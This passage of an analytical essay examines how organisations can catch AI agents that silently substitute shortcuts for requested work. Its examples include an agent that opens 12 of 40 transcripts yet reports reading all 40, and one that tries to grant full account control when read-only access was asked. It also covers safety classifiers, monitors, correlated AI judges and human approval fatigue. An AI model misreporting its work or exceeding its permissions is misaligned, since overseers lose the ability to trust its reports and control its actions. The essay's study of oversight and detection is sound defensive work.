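Doctors face a similar decision when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor treats only if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer later added an imperfect test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. If we treat the manual check in the example as the treatment and a free detector as the test,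 the thresholds are base rates of about 0.4% and 24%. The 10-minute check isn't worth doing below 0.4%, even on flagged tasks, and is worth doing on every task above 24%.

The threshold should be lower when the stakes are higher. If a substitution in a published study would take a 40-hour week to correct, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. The unflagged tasks are then worth checking too, so the detector saves no checking.

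The calculation so far assumes that a check always finds the fault. If it finds a fault only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*sM*). With *s* at one half, the threshold doubles to 6.7%, and checking every task without a detector is no longer worthwhile. People do miss faults. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people each supervised agents through five tasks, and in five of the 40 trials the person failed to identify an existing error. The most frequent agent error was a small mismatch between description and action, such as a log that listed a click on 4 July beside a screenshot with 9 July selected.

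### Checks during a long task

An early check can stop an agent from building further work on a substitution. Zhou and colleagues modelled the time a person needs to confirm a result, trace an error to its first wrong step and correct it, plus the time the agent needs to redo the rest. Their program chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In a five-step example, once the person has confirmed step 1, it schedules further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. In a trial with 48 people and simulated agents, scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end.

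In the model, the current step can be right only if all the earlier ones were. A silent substitution can break that assumption, because the themes reported for 20 transcripts may look right even if the agent opened only eight. A checkpoint would have to cover the log and the groups as well as the themes.

Software can check every tool call, but false alarms add up. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to catch agents leaking information. With a threshold set to flag 5% of calls, the probe flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over a task with 20 independent calls, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per call.

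### Combining two detectors

Suppose the organisation adds a second detector with the same 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, and the two detectors make their errors independently. If the organisation raises an alert when either detector flags a task, it misses only the substitutions that both miss, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the hit rate rises to 99%. The false-alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If it raises an alert only when both detectors flag the task, the hit rate falls to 0.9² = 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1² = 1%.

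AI judges rarely come close to independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judge models to choose the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

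*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

This gives about 1.4 for those three, and 3.5 for a group of ten based on smaller open models, whose average correlation was 0.21.

Applying 0.56 to the two detectors shows how much independence matters, but only as an illustration, because choosing between two responses is a different task from finding a substitution.

| Alert when | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Right | Missed | Total cost in minutes |
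|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single detector flags | 90% | 10% | 140 | 32% | 5 | 2,900 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 99% | 19% | 230 | 22% | 0.5 | 2,450 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 81% | 1% | 50 | 81% | 9.5 | 3,350 |
| Either flags, correlated errors | 94% | 14% | 180 | 26% | 3 | 2,700 |
| Both flag, correlated errors | 86% | 6% | 100 | 43% | 7 | 3,100 |

Raising an alert when either detector fires loses the least time here, although it gives the lowest share of correct alerts. When only one detector fires, the two results cancel out and the probability of a substitution returns to 5%. That is above the 3.3% threshold, so the task is worth checking. If a miss lost less than 200 minutes, the threshold would be above 5%, and raising an alert only when both detectors fire would lose less time.

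Detectors that share a model are likely to share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, which particularly inflates the scores of models from the judge's own provider. Using a different provider may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations within and across providers. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found when it compared language models with models built to make decisions. Mixing frontier judges with weaker open ones did reduce the overlap, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

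Detectors can also fail together because they use the same evidence. Any number of models would fail this way if they all checked a revenue total against the same half of a table. For the interviews, the researcher would gain more by combining a count of opened files with planted answers, because they use different evidence.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a system that blocks dangerous actions by its programming agent, such as deleting files the user never mentioned, when two stages agree. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reviews only what the filter flagged. Adding the second stage cut false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Both stages use the same model and input, so the second re-examines the same evidence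 more carefully. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

### A note, another attempt or a stop

The simplest response is to send a note to the person who will use the result. This suits finished work that nobody has acted on yet, when a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check. The note should give the evidence, such as "12 of 40 files opened". If the evidence shortens the check from ten minutes to one, the threshold falls from 3.3% to 0.3%, and alerts based on much weaker evidence become worth sending.

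Software can instead ask the agent to redo the work, as the checker built by Kaynar and colleagues does once for each rejected answer. This takes none of the person's time if it succeeds, but repeated attempts give a substitution more chances to pass. If an agent makes the same substitution every time and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 19% after one retry and 34% after three. An agent told what was wrong with its report might also fix the wording without redoing the work. For the interviews, the software should accept a second report only if the log records that the agent has opened the other 28 transcripts.

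It makes sense to stop the agent before an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending the themes to a client or overwriting the original files. Stopping prevents harm instead of recording it afterwards, but every false alarm delays sound work. The checking rule still applies, with *c* as the loss from the delay and *M* as the damage from letting the action go ahead. After a weak alert, a developer could therefore let the agent continue reading and sorting but hold the email to the client until someone has checked the work.

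These responses can follow one another. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Sun and colleagues built a review system for OpenAI's Codex agent in which the agent asks about any important unresolved choice before doing work that depends on it. Another review starts before the agent reports, for example after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. The agent carries out these reviews, so they aren't an independent check.

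There is little evidence on how much such interventions improve results. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) evaluated gates on agents' actions and found no significant effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions with its classifier than with manual approval. That comparison used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded them. Neither result concerns silent substitution. An alert can also lead to no action. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June 2026, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

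### Random audits of unflagged work

The five missed substitutions produce no alerts, so the organisation can't learn how common such misses are without checking some of the 860 unflagged tasks. It has to choose those tasks at random, because checking only the suspicious-looking ones would reveal little about the rest.

If a share *q* of unflagged tasks contains a substitution, *n* random checks will all come back clean with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

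*q* ≤ 3/*n*.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

In the example, 90 checks with no substitutions, or 15 hours of work, would lower the bound to the 3.3% threshold and give the organisation good reason to leave unflagged tasks unchecked. At the true rate of 0.6%, an audit of that size would find no substitutions a little under 60% of the time. If it found one, the bound would be about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks audited, and the audit would have to cover just over 140 tasks without finding another to reach the threshold.

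This bound applies to the share of unflagged tasks that contain a substitution, not to the share of substitutions that the detector misses. After 100 clean checks, up to 3% of the 860 unflagged tasks, or about 26, could still contain one. In that case the detector, which caught 45, would have caught only 64% of all substitutions. If a reviewer finds only half of the substitutions in the tasks she checks, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

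Comparing alerts with employreports can't replace a random audit, because employees can report only what they notice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Even if a random audit of 3,000 unflagged runs found no substitutions, one in every 1,000 unflagged runs could still contain one, or tens of thousands in all at that scale.

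## How much still depends on the person's attention?

Automatic checks still require a person's attention before a task starts, when an alert arrives, and wherever no rule applies. A program can count opened files all day without becoming less accurate, but a person has to set the expected number, such as 40.

| Kind of alert | What a person does beforehand | What a person does after an alert | What still needs someone to notice it |
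|---|---|---|---|
| List of known requests | Catches and diagnoses the first case of each type | Narrows the task, reassigns it or does it | Types of request nobody has caught |
| Assessor or probe | Finds the correct results for past tasks | Decides whether to let the system try | Shortcuts on work the system could have done |
| Log check | Specifies the files and the scope | Compares the log with the report | A wrong method that involves no tool call |
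| Planted answers | Predicts the likely substitute and writes the items | Looks at where the misplaced items went | Substitutes nobody predicted |
| Judge model | Describes what the work should look like | Checks the evidence for the verdict | Mistakes the judge shares with the agent |

The preparation takes thought, but a person can choose when to do it and ask a colleague to check it. Responding to alerts takes a little attention many times a day. Noticing a substitution that no rule covers takes attention when no alert has prompted it, and Heller leaves this entirely to the person working with the system.

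### Approving by habit

Before August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command and file change. People tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to figures Anthropic published when it made automatic checking the default for most individual and team plans.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 98% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve about 98% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

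In another Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

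Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%. This looks like the usual decline in vigilance during a long, repetitive task, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

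Having a person review whatever the classifier allows would have added little, according to the published counts. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused six of those, so adding their review would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's. So the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

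Anthropic was studying its own product, and the result favours that product. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. But the prompt showed the dangerous command in full, whereas a silent substitution is by definition missing from the report. There is no obvious reason to expect people who read only the report to do better at catching substitutions.

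If people caught 13.6% of substitutions of a new type, as the testers did overall, they would miss an average of about six before catching one and being able to write a marker for it. At the 5% rate from late in the sessions, they would miss an average of 19. These estimates are rough because nobody has measured how often people catch substitutions in ordinary work.

### Missing what is rare

Dangerous commands are also rare, and rarity alone makes things harder to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. They usually study it by asking people to search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and varying how many pictures contain one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to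 30%.

The effect extends beyond students in laboratories. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers looking for hazards. A reviewer reading an AI system's analysis is doing a different task, and she can spend ten minutes on it and consult a log. But she has the same reason to expect nothing wrong, particularly if the last 30 reports were fine.

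This gives detectors an advantage that a count of right and wrong alerts leaves out. Substitutions are about six times as common among the tasks that the researcher's judge flags as among all her tasks, so she reviews the flagged ones under conditions in which people miss less. Substitutions are much rarer among the unflagged tasks, so someone auditing a random sample of those works under almost the worst conditions for finding any.

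The effect of rarity is surprisingly hard to reduce by making people search more carefully. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, and forced them to wait before answering, but the effect remained. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall but didn't reduce the effect. Having two people search the same picture reduced it in one study but not in another. The eye-tracking result is discouraging for any review screen that only highlights the parts of a report the reviewer has skipped.

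In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task. An instruction to be thorough won't help much if the person has stopped thinking about the task.

### Relying on a detector that makes mistakes

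A detector can also change how carefully a person looks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on this. In their account, complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the others for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an imperfect aid. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong alert.

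The researcher would make an omission error if she accepted one of the five substitutions her judge missed, and a commission error if she discarded one of the 95 sound analyses it wrongly flagged. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. So it would be unwise to rely on a warning telling reviewers to check the detector's verdict themselves.

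People adjust to a bad detector, but not always enough. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, a study of people doing two tasks at once, describes earlier findings by Wickens and Dixon and others that people do better with a highly reliable aid than alone, and depend on it less as it gets worse. Below a reliability of about 75%, however, they may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it.

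The study equates that 75% with a *d′* of 1.35, on the scale Gondil used for predictions of refusal. A detector with a 75% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate would score 1.35. The researcher's judge scores about 2.56, well above that threshold. If detectors' scores follow normal curves of equal width, Advani's word-count classifier would score right at the threshold on new tasks, and Advani's best judge model would score only about 0.5.

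The 75% figure comes from other kinds of work, and the right threshold for any task depends on how well people do it without help. If reviewers catch only 14% of substitutions unaided, a detector that is well under 75% reliable could still be worth having. A company would have to test reviewers with and without the detector to find out.

### Do people lose the skill itself?

Inattention may end as soon as someone removes the aid, but a loss of skill would last longer. The best evidence about skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

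Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

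Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives reasons for caution about this study. The patients before and after differed in several ways, and adjusting for known differences may not have removed the resulting bias. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect detection considerably. The average number of advanced growths (the more dangerous kind) found per examination was almost unchanged. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and noted that seasonal changes could also explain the result.

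Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

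| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Applied directly to their starting rate of 28.3%, the lower end would mean a fall to about 23%. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss of skill nearly as large as the one in Poland.

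The two results may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline could disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would make it more like complacency than lost skill, but it would still persist in an organisation that uses AI every day.

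Aids can also improve detection while people are using them. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which the rate was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without it. The Danish gain was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors, the reverse of the Norwegian result, so it isn't clear who benefits most. Zhou's own hospital found no benefit and stopped using its system.

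Other research suggests that people can keep their skills for longer. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

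### Does more convincing output lead to weaker detection?

Heller expects more convincing output to make detection harder, increase reliance and weaken people's ability to detect substitutions, with each step making the next more likely. Some of these links have much more support than others.

There is some evidence that confident wording hides failures from model judges. In Advani's study, these judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success. People may well react the same way, but for now that is only plausible. It would be easy to test by giving reviewers the same faulty analysis in polished and in clumsy prose.

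Reliance is growing in at least one setting. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic says the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. This doesn't necessarily mean that failures had become harder to detect, because users may have written these rules because the prompts were annoying or because they had good experiences with the agent.

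The link from reliance to weaker detection has the most support, provided it means that people pay less attention while they use the aid. The review of complacency supports it, and so does the Polish study, with the reservations that Zhou gives. Heller makes the stronger claim that people lose the ability to detect because they don't exercise it. The Norwegian trial is evidence against that claim, but it isn't decisive.

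Even if all these links hold, the number of undetected substitutions may not rise. Suppose people use AI for *N* tasks, a share *b* of them contain a substitution, and reviewers catch a share *s* of those. The number that get through is

*N* × *b* × (1 − *s*).

Wolfe's figures show that when targets become rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. If half of 1,000 pictures contain a target, people who miss 7% of the targets miss 35. If only 1% of the pictures contain a target, people who miss 30% of the targets miss three.

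Something similar could happen with AI. OpenAI's monitor flagged deception about 2.3 times as often in o3's responses as in those of the newer gpt-5-thinking. If silent substitution fell by the same proportion, reviewers would see fewer examples and might miss a larger share of them, but the total number missed could still fall. If *s* stayed the same and a company ran more than 2.3 times as many tasks, that total would rise again. Growth in the use of AI therefore supports Heller's conclusion better than fluency does, without assuming any decline in human ability.

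Heller expects the greatest harm in fields such as strategy, ethics, education and care. Evidence from colonoscopy and coding may not apply to these fields. A pathologist can confirm an adenoma under a microscope, and the Polish result depends on that sort of check. There is no equivalent check for whether a strategy document rests on real analysis, so a decline or improvement in detection would be harder to measure there.

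### Asking for a comparison instead of approval

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must arise because plans are more likely than routine commands to need changes. But users can also compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas with a permission prompt they mostly just decide whether the agent should carry on.

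Research on visual search shows more cleanly how the question matters. In an experiment described by Becker and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, and when there was a target, people often chose it. But people also choose an item in every picture without a target. When other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

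The researcher could ask a reviewer to find the two least similar answers in each group, instead of asking whether the groups look right. In a group formed around the word "price", that pair might be "the price put me off" and "the price never put me off". Even a sound report would produce a pair for each group, so someone would still have to decide which pairs reveal a problem. That decision could suffer from the same rarity effect, but it is a small decision, because the person only has to compare two sentences, not reread the whole analysis.

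Software can make other comparisons easier by putting the request, the record and the report on one screen. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier caught it, but a person approving the command would have needed to know what that role permits to notice the mismatch. A screen that listed "read-only billing" beside "full control of the account" would have made it much more obvious.

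For the interviews, the screen might have three lines:

- **Request:** read all 40 transcripts in full and group the answers by meaning.
- **Record:** 12 of 40 files opened; no record of how the answers were grouped.
- **Report:** a close reading of all 40.

The first line should be the researcher's own words, and the second should come from the runtime. If the agent summarised either, it could repeat the report's mistake in the comparison.

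Nobody seems to have tested such a screen for silent substitutions, and layout alone may not be enough. In the small trial by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, people overlooked errors even when a log entry and a contradictory screenshot appeared side by side. Where both sides contain a number, a date or a file name, software should compare them and show the person only the differences. A person would still have to judge the second line above, where the record doesn't show how the agent grouped the answers.

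### Scoping, signalling and repair

Much of the work of catching a substitution is finding out what went wrong and fixing it. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, call this the repair burden and argue that people should evaluate AI collaboration partly by who carries it. They interviewed 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners at large technology organisations about when work with language models went well and when it broke down.

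The interview study distinguishes three patterns. In one-shot assistance, the person makes a request and corrects the result afterwards. In weak collaboration, a long exchange looks like a partnership, but the person still has to work out what the model misunderstood. In grounded collaboration, the system helps bring out assumptions and make misunderstandings visible, so the person no longer carries the whole repair burden. In the researcher's organisation, people carry all of that burden, which includes both the time spent checking flagged tasks and the time lost to missed substitutions.

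The practitioners used scoping, signalling and repair to improve matters. Scoping means narrowing the task, fixing the format and dividing the work into smaller stages. Signalling means getting evidence of what the system has understood, for instance by asking it to restate its assumptions. Repair means providing ways to revise, undo or challenge the result.

Scoping would help with the interviews, because an agent that gets one transcript at a time, with a fixed form to fill in, has less opportunity to skip one. But 40 stages could mean 40 approvals, and after 50 prompts the testers in Anthropic's experiment were refusing only 5% of dangerous commands. It would be better for software to check each form and send the person only the exceptions.

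Signalling has a weakness that the interviews don't address. An agent can restate "group by meaning" correctly and then group by keyword, just as its final report can borrow the words of the request. The researcher would learn more by first having the agent sort six sample answers, including complaints about price that don't use the word "price". This would reveal a misunderstanding of the request, though an agent could still pass the test and then take a shortcut on the full set.

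To make repair easier, she could have the software save the ungrouped answers and link each theme to the answers in it. If she then found that one group was wrong, she could redo it without starting again. Easier repair also lowers *M*, the harm from missing a substitution, so fewer tasks need checking.

Vishwarupe and colleagues based their framework on practitioners' accounts of their own work and didn't set out to measure performance. Their study identifies sensible things to try but doesn't show that any of them catches more substitutions. It also can't include problems the practitioners never noticed, which is a serious gap when substitutions are silent.

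### Planted faults and scheduled audits

Airport security makes rare targets appear more often with a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the image was artificial. Airports use the results to train and monitor staff, and screeners who fall below a set standard must take more training.

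Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the comparison condition, 10% of 250 pictures contained a T. The other condition added 50 pictures to a set of 250 with the same share of targets. For half the students, the added pictures were scattered throughout, and each contained a T and was followed by feedback. This raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%, and these students found more of the real targets. The false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2%.

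*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that this increase is avoidable, at least with simple pictures.

Their second experiment showed a more important limit. People looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were each letter. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Planting only one letter also reduced the other letter's share of all the pictures from 10% to 7.5%.

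Eye tracking in a third experiment helps explain this. People found 75.6% of the real targets when others were planted, compared with 68.0% when none were, but they looked at about the same number of items in pictures without a target. They mainly changed where they looked first, starting with items that resembled the more frequently planted target. In a further experiment, the benefit seemed to come from the impression that targets were common, not from the feedback.

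An organisation could use the same method by adding finished tasks with known substitutions to a reviewer's queue. If all of these involved files the system never opened, the reviewer would probably get better at checking file counts but no better at recognising a keyword sort. The planted cases should therefore include every known type in reasonable numbers. Someone must also remove them before they reach a client.

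Planted faults are of limited use for Heller's proposal because they can only represent types of substitution that someone has already discovered, and software can often detect those without a person. Human attention matters most for substitutions that no rule covers, and the experiment with Ts and Os suggests that planting known faults may not help at all with those.

Planted faults also measure how good the reviewer is, whether or not they make her more alert. If someone plants 20 substitutions and she finds 14, her estimated hit rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That estimate helps the organisation interpret a clean random audit. After 90 checks that find nothing, up to about 29 of the 860 unflagged tasks could still contain a substitution if the reviewer is perfect, and up to about 41 if her hit rate is 70%. The lower hit rate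 doesn't change whether she should check the rest, because each of her checks is also less likely to catch a substitution.

Scheduled audits don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious first. Heller investigated his own case because a count of zero looked odd, and he might have missed a substitution that produced a plausible count. An audit can also suit what people do well, because the reviewer can work in short sessions, away from other tasks, with the original material open and a specific question to answer. For the interviews, she might read five transcripts chosen at random and write down her own themes before looking at the agent's. That would take far longer than approving a report, but she might find a kind of substitution that nobody has listed.
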